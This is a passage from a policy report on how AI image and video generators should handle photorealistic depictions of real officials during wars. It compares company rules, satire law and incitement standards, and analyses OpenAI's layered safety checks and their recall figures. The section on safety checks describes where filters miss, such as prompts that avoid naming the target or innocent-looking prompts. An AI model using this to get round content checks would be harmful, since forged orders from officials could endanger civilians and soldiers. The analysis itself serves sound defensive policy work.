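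OpenAI's guidance page *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, linked to the opt-out form and required users to get a person's explicit consent before editing a picture of them. It also barred users from creating images to impersonate or harass anyone and from misleading people, including by hiding the use of AI. OpenAI's current index, *Terms & policies*, doesn't list the page, so the company may have dropped it.

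For video, OpenAI chose the opposite default. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published on 30 September, ruled out making videos of public figures from text. The company also blocked videos of any real person unless that person had agreed through "cameos", a feature that let users record their own face and voice and decide who could use them. At launch it restricted uploads of photographs with realistic people in them and did not accept video uploads. OpenAI later said it was stricter with Sora than with its image tools because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound.

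For about a month in autumn 2025, OpenAI's published policies allowed users to request a realistic still image of a head of state from ChatGPT, but not a video of one from Sora.

The new default did not work well at first. After the actor Bryan Cranston complained that users had made deepfakes of him without his consent, OpenAI promised better protection in a joint statement on 20 October with him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). Three days earlier, the company had paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. It acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should have the final say over the use of their likeness, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI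 Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos (2)* (2025).

On 29 October OpenAI introduced a single set of usage policies for all its products. A copy of the October text already contains the clause on using a likeness without consent, so the company now applied a version of the consent rule to still images too. The November 2026 revision mainly concerned other matters, such as training rival models, protecting children and working with security agencies.

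The consent clause makes the opt-out list much less necessary, if OpenAI still keeps one. Even if an official hasn't joined the list, the clause prohibits making a realistic picture of them without consent if it could be mistaken for a photograph. Joining would mostly stop caricatures and obvious jokes, which OpenAI said in March 2025 that it wanted to allow.

OpenAI loosened Sora's rules slightly before closing the app. By March 2026, users could animate photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone pictured had agreed, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Public figures could still appear only if they had set up their own "characters", the new name for cameos. OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April and scheduled developer access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The November service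 terms still mention Sora cameos.

### One request under each kind of rule

Suppose a user asks for a photorealistic video in which a named, serving army chief falsely announces a ceasefire from midnight. The user could be a film director, a teacher preparing a crisis exercise or a forger, and all three might type the same prompt.

If the offence is deception, the director and the teacher have done nothing wrong, and Google's impersonation clause permits their video as long as they disclose that it is synthetic. The forger breaks the rule, but only when he posts the clip as real, which Google cannot see when he requests it. Google also doesn't define "explicit disclosure". A caption across the screen surely counts, but an invisible watermark probably doesn't, because a soldier watching on his phone would never notice it.

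SpaceXSI's ban on deceptive impersonation raises the same problem, but its false-light clause may go further. A generated video of a general announcing a ceasefire that his government has rejected would make him look disloyal, perhaps mutinous. That could put him in a false light even if the user never claimed the video was real. SpaceXSI gives no examples that would settle the question.

OpenAI's likeness clause is quicker to apply. The request breaks the rule whoever makes it, because the general has not consented and viewers could mistake the video for a real announcement. The teacher can still ask for a cartoon or a fictional general. That is harder for the director if the film is about real events.

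However, requiring consent protects the general but not the people listening to him. He might agree to appear in a fake announcement to help his own army lure enemy soldiers out of their trenches, and the likeness clause would then allow it. To block it, OpenAI would have to rely on its separate ban on deceit, or on the requirement that national security users get its approval.

Rules about violence and hate don't apply to the video, because it shows a man in uniform calling for peace, with no blood, threats or slurs. Yet soldiers who believed it could leave cover and be killed. If the general instead told a crowd to burn down a neighbourhood, each company could refuse under its rules on violence, whether or not he consented. OpenAI's approach of March 2025 combined such rules with the opt-out list, so OpenAI might well have allowed a realistic still of the ceasefire announcement, unless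 the general had asked not to be depicted or the company had spotted an attempt at impersonation.

The Gemini guideline comes closest to addressing the real danger. A false ceasefire announcement is inaccurate news about ongoing violence, whether a real official or an invented spokesman delivers it. But to apply the guideline, Google has to know the announcement is false. A model trained months earlier has no information about whether the two sides agreed to a ceasefire this morning. A model with access to current news could check, and OpenAI's image generator has a mode that can search the web before it creates an image. But early reports from a war are often wrong, and they don't include secret talks.

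### People the rules leave in doubt

A regional official in Ukraine or a district police chief in India is a real person, so the general rules at OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI protect him as much as they protect a president. Measures that apply only to "public figures", "celebrities" or a "prominent person" may not cover him. The Sora 2 system card and Google Cloud's descriptions of its filters do not specify how well known someone must be, so a commander whom everybody in one province recognises might not qualify.

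Ordinary people who find fakes of themselves can file a complaint with Google, but they must use a personal account and complete a selfie check, which is available only in some regions. A ministry's press office therefore cannot complain for its minister. The process covers images and videos made with Google's tools, but not audio files. If a complaint succeeds, Google may restrict the account of the person who made the fake, but a request to remove the content must go through a different form.

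An obscure officer can become army chief overnight, and forgers may want to fake images of him the same day. A rule that covers everyone already protects him, but a filter for prominent people must be updated to include him, and none of the companies commits to updating one after a coup, an election or a reshuffle. The general rules also protect officials who have left their posts, such as Lieutenant General Katiyar, whom forgers presented as a serving commander after he had retired.

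The rules are less clear about leaders of armed groups. Read literally, they protect a militia leader from impersonation as much as a minister. But Google bans content that facilitates terrorism, and SpaceXSI bans "pro-terrorist activities", so the companies might refuse even a truthful, clearly labelled reconstruction of his speech if they consider his group terrorist. The rules do not explain whose list of terrorist groups applies, and the parties to a war usually disagree about that. Under a consent rule, a documentary maker would need a wanted man's permission to create a realistic likeness of him. If he is in hiding, he is also unlikely to complain to Google about a bad likeness if that means sending a selfie.

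The recently dead fall outside this report's definition of an official, but in a war people may not know who is dead. If an air strike kills a commander and his side denies it, a fake video of him giving orders the next morning could keep his troops fighting, while a fake image of his body could lead them to stop. Google's ban on impersonation covers both the living and the dead, so it applies whether or not the commander is dead. OpenAI's likeness clause depends on consent, and the company doesn't state whether a dead person's family can give it. OpenAI let estates ask for a dead person's likeness to be kept out of Sora videos, but its current usage policies do not mention the dead.

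## Satire, reporting and incitement: how to judge a request

Even with written rules, a company has to judge individual requests, and a cartoonist, a documentary maker and a forger may all ask for a depiction of the same minister. There are serious arguments for five positions on how to decide. They differ mostly on who should make the decision and how much the company needs to know.

### Five positions

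The simplest policy is to ban photorealistic depictions of living officials. No major company seems to apply such a ban to officials as such, but OpenAI tried to block all public figures in DALL·E, and Google's filters for developers reject realistic pictures of prominent people. A ban requires very little judgment, because the company only has to recognise a face, not work out whether a user is a teacher or a forger, or whether a ceasefire is real. Satirists can still ask for drawings, but a ban also blocks people who deceive nobody, such as a film-maker reconstructing a cabinet meeting. It works least well for lesser-known officials, because a system that recognises a president may not recognise a provincial commander, and forgeries of these officials would be the hardest to expose.

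A consent rule would allow a realistic depiction only if the official agreed to it, which is roughly OpenAI's current position. The argument for it is that people own their faces and voices, whether they are ministers or nurses, and that the company can ask for permission without taking a political view. This is hard to fault for the nurse, but a minister has power over other people, who may have good reasons to show him in ways he dislikes. He will approve the heroic portrait and refuse the parody, so the rule favours propaganda. His consent also does not protect soldiers who believe a fake announcement he agreed to.

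In practice, protection may depend on who complains. Munshi (2025) points out in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* that OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, while other dead historical figures stayed available.

An opt-out list lets anyone depict an official until the official objects. OpenAI adopted this approach for images in March 2025.

Under a harm test, the company judges each request by whether the result would deceive people about something important or incite them to violence. Google's and SpaceXSI's bans on deceptive impersonation are partial versions of this test. Its great advantage is that it targets the actual danger and leaves everything else alone. But the company has to predict things it can't see, and two reviewers, or one system working in two languages, may judge the same request differently.

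Finally, a company could tighten its rules temporarily when violence breaks out. Meta has a Crisis Policy Protocol for its platforms, which it activates for particular countries. Minnesota's election law originally took a similar approach, restricting deepfakes of candidates only in the 90 days before a vote. The same clip can do more damage when people are armed and frightened, and a short restriction limits less speech than a permanent one. But a crisis rule also restricts satire when governments are making their gravest decisions, and somebody has to announce when the crisis starts.

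### Could a leader opt out of satire?

Joanne Jang's case for the opt-out list, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, starts from a bias she sees in her own company. Staff considering a new feature easily imagine its worst use, and broad restrictions feel safe. They rarely count what people lose when the system refuses, because nobody sees the joke or the lesson that never got made. Jang describes colleagues wondering whether the world needs better memes if someone could use them to hurt people. She thinks this framing is flawed because it means every small, everyday benefit has to be justified against a hypothetical disaster.

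She also argues that employees of an AI lab "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. With the opt-out list, OpenAI left the decision to the people depicted instead of ranking them by importance.

This works well enough for an actor or an athlete. But if a president orders an unpopular offensive and then joins the list, every cartoonist who uses the tool loses him as a subject, probably without learning why. OpenAI has avoided being the arbiter by letting the person with the most to gain from a refusal decide. Jang's point about unseen losses counts against her own policy, because nobody will see the cartoons that the president prevented.

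OpenAI could point out that artists can still satirize a president who opts out of its generator by drawing him by hand or using another tool, but this becomes less reassuring as more artists rely on a few generators. OpenAI could also object that an exception for officials would force it to start ranking people again, but it could usually check public records to see who holds an office instead of judging who is important. This is harder where the war is partly about who holds the office, such as in a country with two rival governments.

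A narrower list that let officials refuse photorealistic depictions but not caricature would remove most of the objection. It would add little to OpenAI's existing likeness clause, though, because most of what the full list adds is the power to block caricature, which is also the hardest part to defend. OpenAI does not appear to have published the names on the list, so outsiders cannot tell whether any leader has used it to block caricature.

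### The Rabat test for incitement

The United Nations has the most useful guidance on when speech becomes incitement. Experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in Morocco in October 2012, and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published it in its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan interprets a treaty clause that obliges states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. It proposes six factors for courts to assess before they treat a statement as a crime.

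Context is the social and political situation when someone makes and spreads the statement. An insult is more dangerous in a town where a mob burned shops last night than in a quiet one.

The speaker's standing with the audience also matters. With a deepfake, the audience believes it is hearing a minister, but the forger may be someone with no influence. It makes sense to consider the minister's standing when estimating the danger, and the forger when assigning blame.

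Incitement under the treaty requires intent. Negligence and recklessness are not enough, because the treaty refers to advocacy and incitement rather than mere circulation. A satirist whose parody spreads and unintentionally starts a fight is therefore not an inciter in this sense.

Content and form covers how provocative and direct the statement is, its style, and the arguments it uses. Extent covers the size of the audience, how and how often the statement is distributed, and whether the audience could act on the incitement. A leaflet handed to ten people scores lower on extent than a national broadcast.

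The last factor, likelihood, requires a reasonable probability that the speech would lead fairly directly to action against the target group. Speech can be a crime even if nobody acts on it, as when a crowd ignores a call to burn down a temple.

The Rabat Plan of Action sets a threshold for criminal punishment, so a company can reasonably refuse to make pictures that no court should punish anyone for. The plan also concerns hatred of groups, which leaves a large gap in wartime. A fake surrender by an army chief could get soldiers killed, but it would not count as incitement under the plan's test because it expresses no hatred of anyone. A company needs a separate rule for false orders and announcements.

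Mocking a religion is also not incitement in itself. The experts recommended that states repeal their blasphemy laws, and wrote that religious freedom does not include a right to have a religion that is "free from criticism or ridicule". A generator that refused every irreverent drawing of a cleric would be applying a rule like the ones the experts wanted repealed.

A generator and a platform can observe very different parts of the test:

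| Factor | What a generator can observe at the request | What a platform can observe later |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Language, perhaps the user's country, and current news if it can search | What else is spreading, and where |
| Speaker | The official depicted, but not who will post the file | The account, its followers and what it claims to be |
| Intent | The stated purpose, the wording and earlier requests | The caption and the account's history |
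| Content and form | Nearly everything | Everything, including later edits |
| Extent | Nothing | Views, shares and audience |
| Likelihood | A guess based on the other factors | Comments, user reports and local warnings |

The generator's decision should therefore depend mainly on the content and form of the requested image or video. It can also take the stated purpose into account, but a forger can falsely claim that a request is for a history lesson.

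### What the Oversight Board has decided

A platform can observe more, but it may not review what gets reported. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about individual posts, describes an example in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). On 15 June 2025, two days into that month's war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from the Israeli city of Haifa. The poster was in the Philippines. Six users reported the post and a Meta classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, but nobody reviewed it, and it drew more than 700,000 views. When the Board took up the case, Meta replied that the video did not contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm, noting that no local partner had flagged it.

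SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 10 March that the Board had decided Meta should have given the video its "High Risk AI" label but did not have to remove it. The Board held that misleading people is not alone a legitimate reason to restrict expression. There has to be a further harm, such as violence, and the company should choose the least intrusive measure that would prevent it. The Board saw no sign that the video would lead Israelis to attack one another or affect their government's response. Some members thought a label was too weak and wanted Meta to limit the reach of such videos during armed conflicts, because fakes can do serious damage without causing immediate violence, for example by making it harder for people to hold a government to account.

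This reasoning is only partly useful for generators. Meta can label a post and leave it up, but a generator has to respond before anyone knows where the file will go. The nearest equivalent to a label is a safe completion, which answers a risky request with a harmless version, such as a drawing instead of a photograph. This is less intrusive than a refusal and does more than a label that someone can crop out.

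The Haifa video showed no official. The Board went further in the case of a local politician in the United Kingdom, finding that Meta should remove a deepfake of the politician. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists it as faking the politician's views on immigration. A rule that covered only real office-holders would miss some fakes. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes altered news footage in which a young volunteer appeared to introduce herself as newly appointed to an official health role and to give advice she had never given.

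### Satire that loses its caption

A cartoon is obviously a joke. Photorealistic parody gets much of its humour from looking real, so a spoof campaign advertisement in which a candidate calmly recites her own failings would not work as a drawing. But the more closely a parody imitates the real thing, the more viewers need a caption to recognise it as a joke, and many will never see the caption.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, an American who makes political parodies, posted to YouTube an AI-generated video in which Vice President Kamala Harris seemed to say things she never said. He labelled it as parody and disclosed the editing. Elon Musk then shared it on X without mentioning either fact, and a Minnesota state legislator named Franson shared Musk's post.

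The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) recounts a federal appeals court's February 2026 ruling on Kohls and Franson's challenge to the law. The court found that Kohls's labelled parodies were not deepfakes under the statute, because viewers could not reasonably take them as fact, but that Franson's unlabelled copy of one of them arguably was. The court left the law in force without deciding whether it was constitutional, because Kohls had not shown that the law had injured him and Franson had waited 16 months to sue.

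Kohls did better in California. The state's law, AB 2839, banned realistic fakes of candidates and elected officials that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer. A spokesman for the governor told Fortune (2024) that satire was alive and well in California.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down on free speech grounds. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited robocalls, allegedly in President Biden's voice, that urged New Hampshire voters not to vote. But the law also covered parody. Ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real, and California had argued that a voter could believe the Harris video. The disclaimer would have filled the entire screen in many videos,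 which, Mendez wrote, "would kill the joke". The law also didn't cover fakes that flattered a candidate, and Mendez found it too vague, because a fake clip of a candidate promising open borders might repel some voters and delight others.

The order protects only the people who sued. Earlier the same month, Mendez had struck down a companion law, AB 2655. It would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that Mendez found that the law conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for most of what users post. That ruling was not based on satire.

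Other states have also lost in court. In January 2026 a federal judge held Hawaii's law unconstitutional in a case brought by the satirical site The Babylon Bee (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). In September a judge ruled against Montana's law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). A month earlier, Montana's regulator had concluded that the AI mailers at issue were satire, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, 2026).

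None of this binds OpenAI or Google. The First Amendment limits the government, so, as Munshi notes, a company is probably free to restrict what users make with its product. The California case also concerned elections, where there is time to rebut false claims. Mendez preferred fact-checking and counter-speech to censorship, but a false ceasefire announcement might get people killed within an hour.

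One of his suggestions does apply to war. He wrote that California could have limited its law to demonstrably false statements about matters such as the time and place of voting. Claims about when a ceasefire begins, which road is safe or whether the army has surrendered are just as specific. A generator can detect such a claim in a request without judging anyone's politics, and it can refuse to depict a real commander making it, even if the claim can't be verified.

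For other parodies, the company should ignore any promised caption and ask whether the clip would still look like a joke if someone reposted it without its title or caption. A video of Putin and Zelensky dancing would pass this test, but the Ukrainian video of a synthetic Putin confessing to war crimes in Mariupol would fail, because viewers learned from its title that it was imaginary.

Some clips will be borderline. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) describes an eight-second clip in which the politician Péter Magyar shows exaggerated frustration at automated campaign calls. Meta left the clip up, and the Oversight Board took the case in April 2026. In a comment on the case, the European fact-checkers' network EFCSN (2026) argued that Meta should label a video whenever there is a reasonable risk that it will mislead a significant part of the public. By that standard,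 some exaggerated videos would still need a label.

### Reporting and reconstruction

Journalists have a weaker case for using photorealism than satirists do. Imitation is often the point of a parody, but a news report is supposed to show what happened. If two ministers met in secret and the minutes later leaked, a reporter would know who attended and what they decided, but probably not who frowned or leaned across the table. A photorealistic reconstruction has to invent those details, and viewers can't tell them apart from the documented ones. A drawing invents them too, but viewers expect it to.

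Fact-checkers rarely need a new deepfake. They can show stills from the one they are debunking, with a large mark across them, beside the original footage. An outlet therefore loses very little if a generator refuses to recreate a fake of General Dwivedi for a fact-check. Refusing to draw a diagram of how the forger altered the general's lip movements would be a more serious over-refusal.

Newsrooms set their own rules on synthetic images, and the Rabat experts thought self-regulation, where it works, was the best way to handle professional questions in the media. The experts also asked journalists to report in context, factually and sensitively. Such rules govern what a newsroom publishes, so a generator company doesn't need to enforce them, but it can't rely on them either. During the Iran war, German outlets published pictures from an agency that also supplied material that was very likely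 AI-generated. Even when a newsroom requires a label, the label no longer helps once someone has copied the picture without it.

A company could give accredited journalists more freedom, but this would favour large outlets over the freelancers who do much of the reporting from war zones. It would also give forgers a reason to steal a journalist's account. A better approach is to offer everyone a safer version, either a drawn reconstruction or a realistic one with the word "reconstruction" built into the picture throughout.

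### Six requests

The table applies each position on its own, without companies' other bans on deception or hate. It assumes that a crisis rule, once in force, blocks all photorealistic depictions of officials from the affected countries.

| Request | Ban | Consent rule | Opt-out list | Harm test | Crisis rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of two defence ministers | Allow | Allow | Allow unless either has opted out | Allow | Allow |
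| Photorealistic army chief announcing surrender | Refuse | Refuse unless he agrees | Allow unless he has opted out | Refuse | Refuse |
| Labelled, photorealistic reconstruction of a documented meeting | Refuse | Refuse unless everyone shown agrees | Allow unless someone shown has opted out | Allow, with conditions | Refuse |
| Photorealistic minister insulting a faith during riots | Refuse | Refuse unless he agrees | Allow unless he has opted out | Refuse | Refuse |
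| Photorealistic official in a media-literacy lesson | Refuse | Refuse unless the official agrees | Allow unless the official has opted out | Allow if the content is harmless | Refuse |
| Photorealistic message for the army's own press office | Refuse | Allow if the officer agrees | Allow | Allow if true and clearly marked | Refuse |

The cartoon should be easy to judge. Suppose it shows the two ministers fighting over a sandcastle while the tide comes in. Nobody could mistake it for a photograph, and it incites nothing. The only obstacle is the opt-out list, which applies only because one of the ministers dislikes being drawn. A cartoon that portrayed a whole people as vermin, by contrast, might fail a harm test.

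The surrender video is dangerous whatever the user's purpose, because anyone can cut it out of a film or a lesson and post it as news. If the generator refuses to make it, a film director can still have an actor play the general. The generator could also offer the director an invented officer in an invented uniform. An opt-out list would wrongly allow the video unless the general had already joined the list.

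The reconstructed meeting is a closer call. Under a consent rule, a minister who denies that the meeting happened can veto any realistic picture of it, even if the denial is false. A harm test would allow the reconstruction if the label stays inside the frame and the participants say only what the minutes record. The company can't always check the minutes, so if it has doubts, or if the meeting concerned an order to troops, it should offer a drawing instead.

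The Rabat factors give a fairly clear result for the request to show the minister insulting the faith, even though half of them can't be observed. The riots make the context about as dangerous as it can be, the apparent speaker has authority, and the insult is in the prompt. The user's intent and the eventual audience are unknown. Mobs might feel licensed to attack the insulted group, which is the danger the Rabat Plan addresses. Members of that group might instead attack the minister's community in revenge, which fits the plan less well because nobody advocated it. Refusing is right in either case. If the minister really did say it, a reporter can use the real recording.

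A teacher who wants to show a class how deepfakes work could make one of the head teacher, with permission. If the deepfake has to show an official, it could show him praising the school's lunch menu and be visibly marked as fake. The pupils can learn about lip movements without seeing him order a retreat. The teacher should also include some real clips, so that the pupils don't learn to distrust genuine footage.

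The press office's request is the hardest of the six to judge. Suppose it wants a video of a general reading a text he has approved, because he can't safely travel to a studio. The message is true and he consents, so most arguments against deepfakes don't apply. But the company can't easily tell a press office from an impostor, and an army that releases synthetic messages teaches its soldiers to accept them. Even synthetic footage of a real event can cause trouble. The Oversight Board recalls that Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Tehran's Evin Prison. The attack was real, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated. The general would do better to film himself on a phone. If he still wants a synthetic video, the generator should put a permanent mark in the picture, and it should refuse if the message gives an order or announces a ceasefire.

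The harm test gives the most sensible answers, but several of them depend on facts that the company can't verify. The best policy therefore combines the test with part of the ban. The company would refuse photorealistic clips of real officials giving orders, announcing surrenders or ceasefires, or insulting a religious or ethnic group, whatever reason the user gives. It would allow drawings unless they incite violence themselves. It would apply the harm test to everything in between, usually compromising on a drawing or a visible mark. How cautious the company should be with doubtful requests depends on how it weighs a wrong refusal against a missed forgery.

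### Both sides of a war

An even-handed system gives the same answer when a user swaps one side's general for the other's. But a rule with neutral wording can still protect one side much better if the company has thousands of photographs of one army's commanders and very few of the other's, or if its reviewers read only one of the languages. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had fact-checkers in Israel but none in Iran.

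Even-handedness also means treating flattering and damaging fakes alike. California's law failed partly because it punished only the damaging ones. In a war, a fake video of a general declaring victory may be as dangerous as a fake surrender, for example by leading families to return to a town that the enemy is still shelling. Companies also shouldn't favour whichever army seems to be in the right. If a company helped a user forge orders telling an invader's soldiers to desert, even for excellent reasons, it would have little defence when the invader's side asked for the same service.

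A crisis rule can also treat the two sides of a war unequally if it starts applying to them on different dates. Meta had applied its crisis protocol to Israel since the attacks of 7 October 2023, but it added Iran only when the June 2025 war began, about 20 months later. There were good reasons for the gap, since Israel was already fighting in Gaza. But if such a protocol blocked realistic depictions of officials, users could have made realistic pictures of Iranian commanders but not Israeli ones during those 20 months.

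The end of a conflict is harder to date than its beginning. Israel and Iran announced a ceasefire on 24 June 2025, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A company that had lifted its restrictions at the ceasefire would have had to reimpose them eight months later, and its staff probably would not have seen the attack coming. Minnesota's law avoids this problem because election dates are known in advance.

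Governments are poor judges of when the rule should take effect. A government that is losing a war may deny that there is one, and a government that faces peaceful protests may declare an emergency to suppress cartoons. The company has fewer motives to lie, but it may know little about the country and want to keep its customers there. It could reduce these problems by publishing its criteria in advance, such as confirmed deaths reported by several independent organisations, and by applying the rule to every party to the conflict on the same day. The restrictions should lapse after a fixed period unless the company renews them and explains why.

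Riots may be over before anyone can apply such criteria. This is a good reason to refuse the most dangerous requests at all times, and to use a crisis declaration for measures that need staff, such as adding reviewers who speak the local language. Declaring a crisis does not by itself change how content is moderated. Meta's crisis protocol was active for both countries when the Haifa video appeared, but Meta's automated moderation kept using the same models and thresholds.

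## How a request is checked and blocked

The effectiveness of a rule against realistic clips of officials giving orders depends on the software that applies it. People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and one of the current models can finish a low-quality picture in six seconds. Human reviewers can't look at them all, so other AI models do most of the checking. A safety stack is the sequence of checks on a request, its uploaded images and the finished output.

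### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a general, names him, and asks for a ten-second video of him telling his troops to leave a town. OpenAI has described the checks on its image tools and on Sora 2, which has closed, and together these descriptions cover every stage of such a request.

In ChatGPT, the request first reaches the chat model, which decides whether to call the generator. The model has access to the earlier conversation, so it might detect that the user has just asked how to make a clip look leaked. It can't see the finished video or verify the user's stated purpose.

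In March 2025 OpenAI measured how much the chat model's refusals added to the later layers, using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get forbidden images. The refusals raised the share of attempts that ended safely from 95.5% to 97.1%. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the gain was smaller, from 92.9% to 93.2%. With the refusals, the system also blocked more requests that OpenAI's policy allowed.

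The prompt check comes next. In April 2026 this was a set of classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). By September, OpenAI was using language models to compare each request with its policies. This check has a good chance of stopping our example, because the prompt contains the general's name, his rank and the order he is supposed to give. The prompt would provide much less information if it said only "this man" and relied on the photograph to identify him and his role.

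Another check covers the uploaded photograph. In 2025 OpenAI used a classifier that labelled each image as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. It could not distinguish officials from other people. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it found 99% of the photorealistic people but labelled only 77.6% of the adults as adults, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. At launch the image tool did not edit realistic pictures of children, so it could have refused to edit a photograph of a young-looking officer labelled as a child.

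OpenAI now also inspects uploads with a safety reasoning model that handles both images and text. The September 2026 version of the stack analyses the upload and the prompt together. This matters for officials because a portrait of a general and a request for a man raising a white flag are each harmless alone, but combined they can produce a fake image of the general surrendering. The check still can't establish consent, because a photograph from a ministry's website looks the same whether or not the general agreed to its use.

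The generator can then offer a safe completion, such as a drawing or an invented officer. If it does make the video, the output check examines it before the user sees it. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran its checks on the video's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the speech. The transcript would reveal the order to leave the town even if the prompt had only hinted at it. But a transcript doesn't record whose voice it is, and the output check can't cover the caption or edits the user adds afterwards.

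Some misuse can be seen only across many requests. A user might make twenty clips of the same general in one night, each acceptable on its own. With Sora 2, OpenAI used automated tools and human review to find such patterns, and users could report videos in the app. OpenAI conceded that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

Developers who use OpenAI's models can sometimes learn which layer of checks blocked them. *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that gave the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual". The developer who posted it complained that ChatGPT allowed what the developer service refused. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the same company may run different checks in different products. A newspaper whose cartoon was blocked would also find such a message more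 useful than a bare refusal, because it would know that the block was triggered by the finished picture and not the request.

### How the layers combine

OpenAI's evaluation of ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April 2026, gives the clearest figures on how these layers work together. OpenAI wrote 3,112 adversarial prompts, meant to produce images that break its policies on violence, sexual content and other matters, and generated an image from each. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and by consensus 685 (22.0%) broke the policies. OpenAI then worked out which of those 685 images each layer would have caught.

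The image layer caught 598 of the 685 policy-violating images, so its recall, the share of violating items that a check catches, was 87.3%. The prompt layer caught 529, or 77.2%, but the image layer missed only 60 of those. Together the two layers caught 658 images, a combined recall of 96.1%, and missed 27.

The remaining combinations can be found by subtraction. The table also includes thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before making the picture.

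| Violating images | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image layer caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 | 49 |
| Neither layer caught | 27 | 58 |
| Total violating | 685 | 464 |
| Total generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |

A second layer is most useful if it catches the images that the first one misses. In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If these failures had been unrelated, about 2.9% of the violating images, or 20, would have got past both layers. In fact 27 did, so the layers share some weaknesses, but not many.

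OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the adversarial prompts led to a safe result. This figure includes the 2,427 images that broke no policy, so it is a better measure of the whole system, while the 96.1% figure is better for judging the checks alone.

In thinking mode, 6.7% of the images broke the policies, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. OpenAI says this is because it trained the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Thinking mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough of them, which is why the total is 6,944. However, the combined recall was lower in thinking mode, at 87.5%.

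The most likely reason is that thinking mode had already dealt with the easy cases. A prompt that openly asks for a forged surrender is easy to turn into something harmless, but the problem is harder for both the generator and the checks to detect when a prompt asks for a general at a table with two foreign officers. The prompt layer's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, a much larger drop than the image layer's, which is what we would expect if the prompts that still caused trouble looked innocent. The repeated runs may also have contributed, since one difficult prompt could produce several of the 58 missed images.

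The two modes were almost equally safe for the user. In standard mode, 22.0% of images broke the policies and the checks missed 3.9% of those, so about 0.9% of all images were violations that would have reached the user. In thinking mode, 6.7% of images broke the policies and the checks missed 12.5% of those, which gives about 0.8%. Comparing the modes by recall alone would make thinking mode look much more dangerous, because recall does not reflect how often each mode produced violations.

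All of these figures depend on the grader. If it mistakes a fake provincial commander for an anonymous soldier, it may count the image as safe. The image is then left out of the 685, and missing it doesn't lower the layers' measured recall. OpenAI didn't break down the April results by type of violation, so they don't show how well the checks work for officials in particular. It also didn't report, in April or September, how often the checks blocked images that its policies allow.

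### Political images and fabricated people

In September 2026, OpenAI published results by policy area for the two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts for which an unsafe image got past every check.

| Policy area | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |
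| All areas | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

The percentages in the political row fit a test of only 282 prompts, in which Images 2.0 let through three unsafe images, Flare two and Sunburst one. Sunburst's apparent two-thirds cut in political failures would therefore be a difference of two images. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the models in unsafe images shown, in the political category or any other.

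OpenAI's test could hardly have found a significant difference between the two models for political images. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same prompts and counts only those where the outcomes differ. Even if Sunburst had let nothing through, the difference would not have been significant. The models would have differed on exactly three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour. If the models were equally good, three such prompts would all favour the same one a quarter of the time, and the usual threshold for significance is one time in twenty.

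The low political figures may also be due more to the prompts than to the checks. With Images 2.0, 89.4% of the political prompts produced a safe image without any block, compared with 10.4% of the sexual ones. Either the model handles political requests cautiously or OpenAI's political prompts were rather mild. Of the roughly 30 political cases that did go wrong, the checks blocked about 27 and missed three, a recall of roughly 90%, compared with nearly 98% for sexual images. These results give no reason to think the checks work better on political images than on sexual ones, though 30 cases are too few to prove that they work worse.

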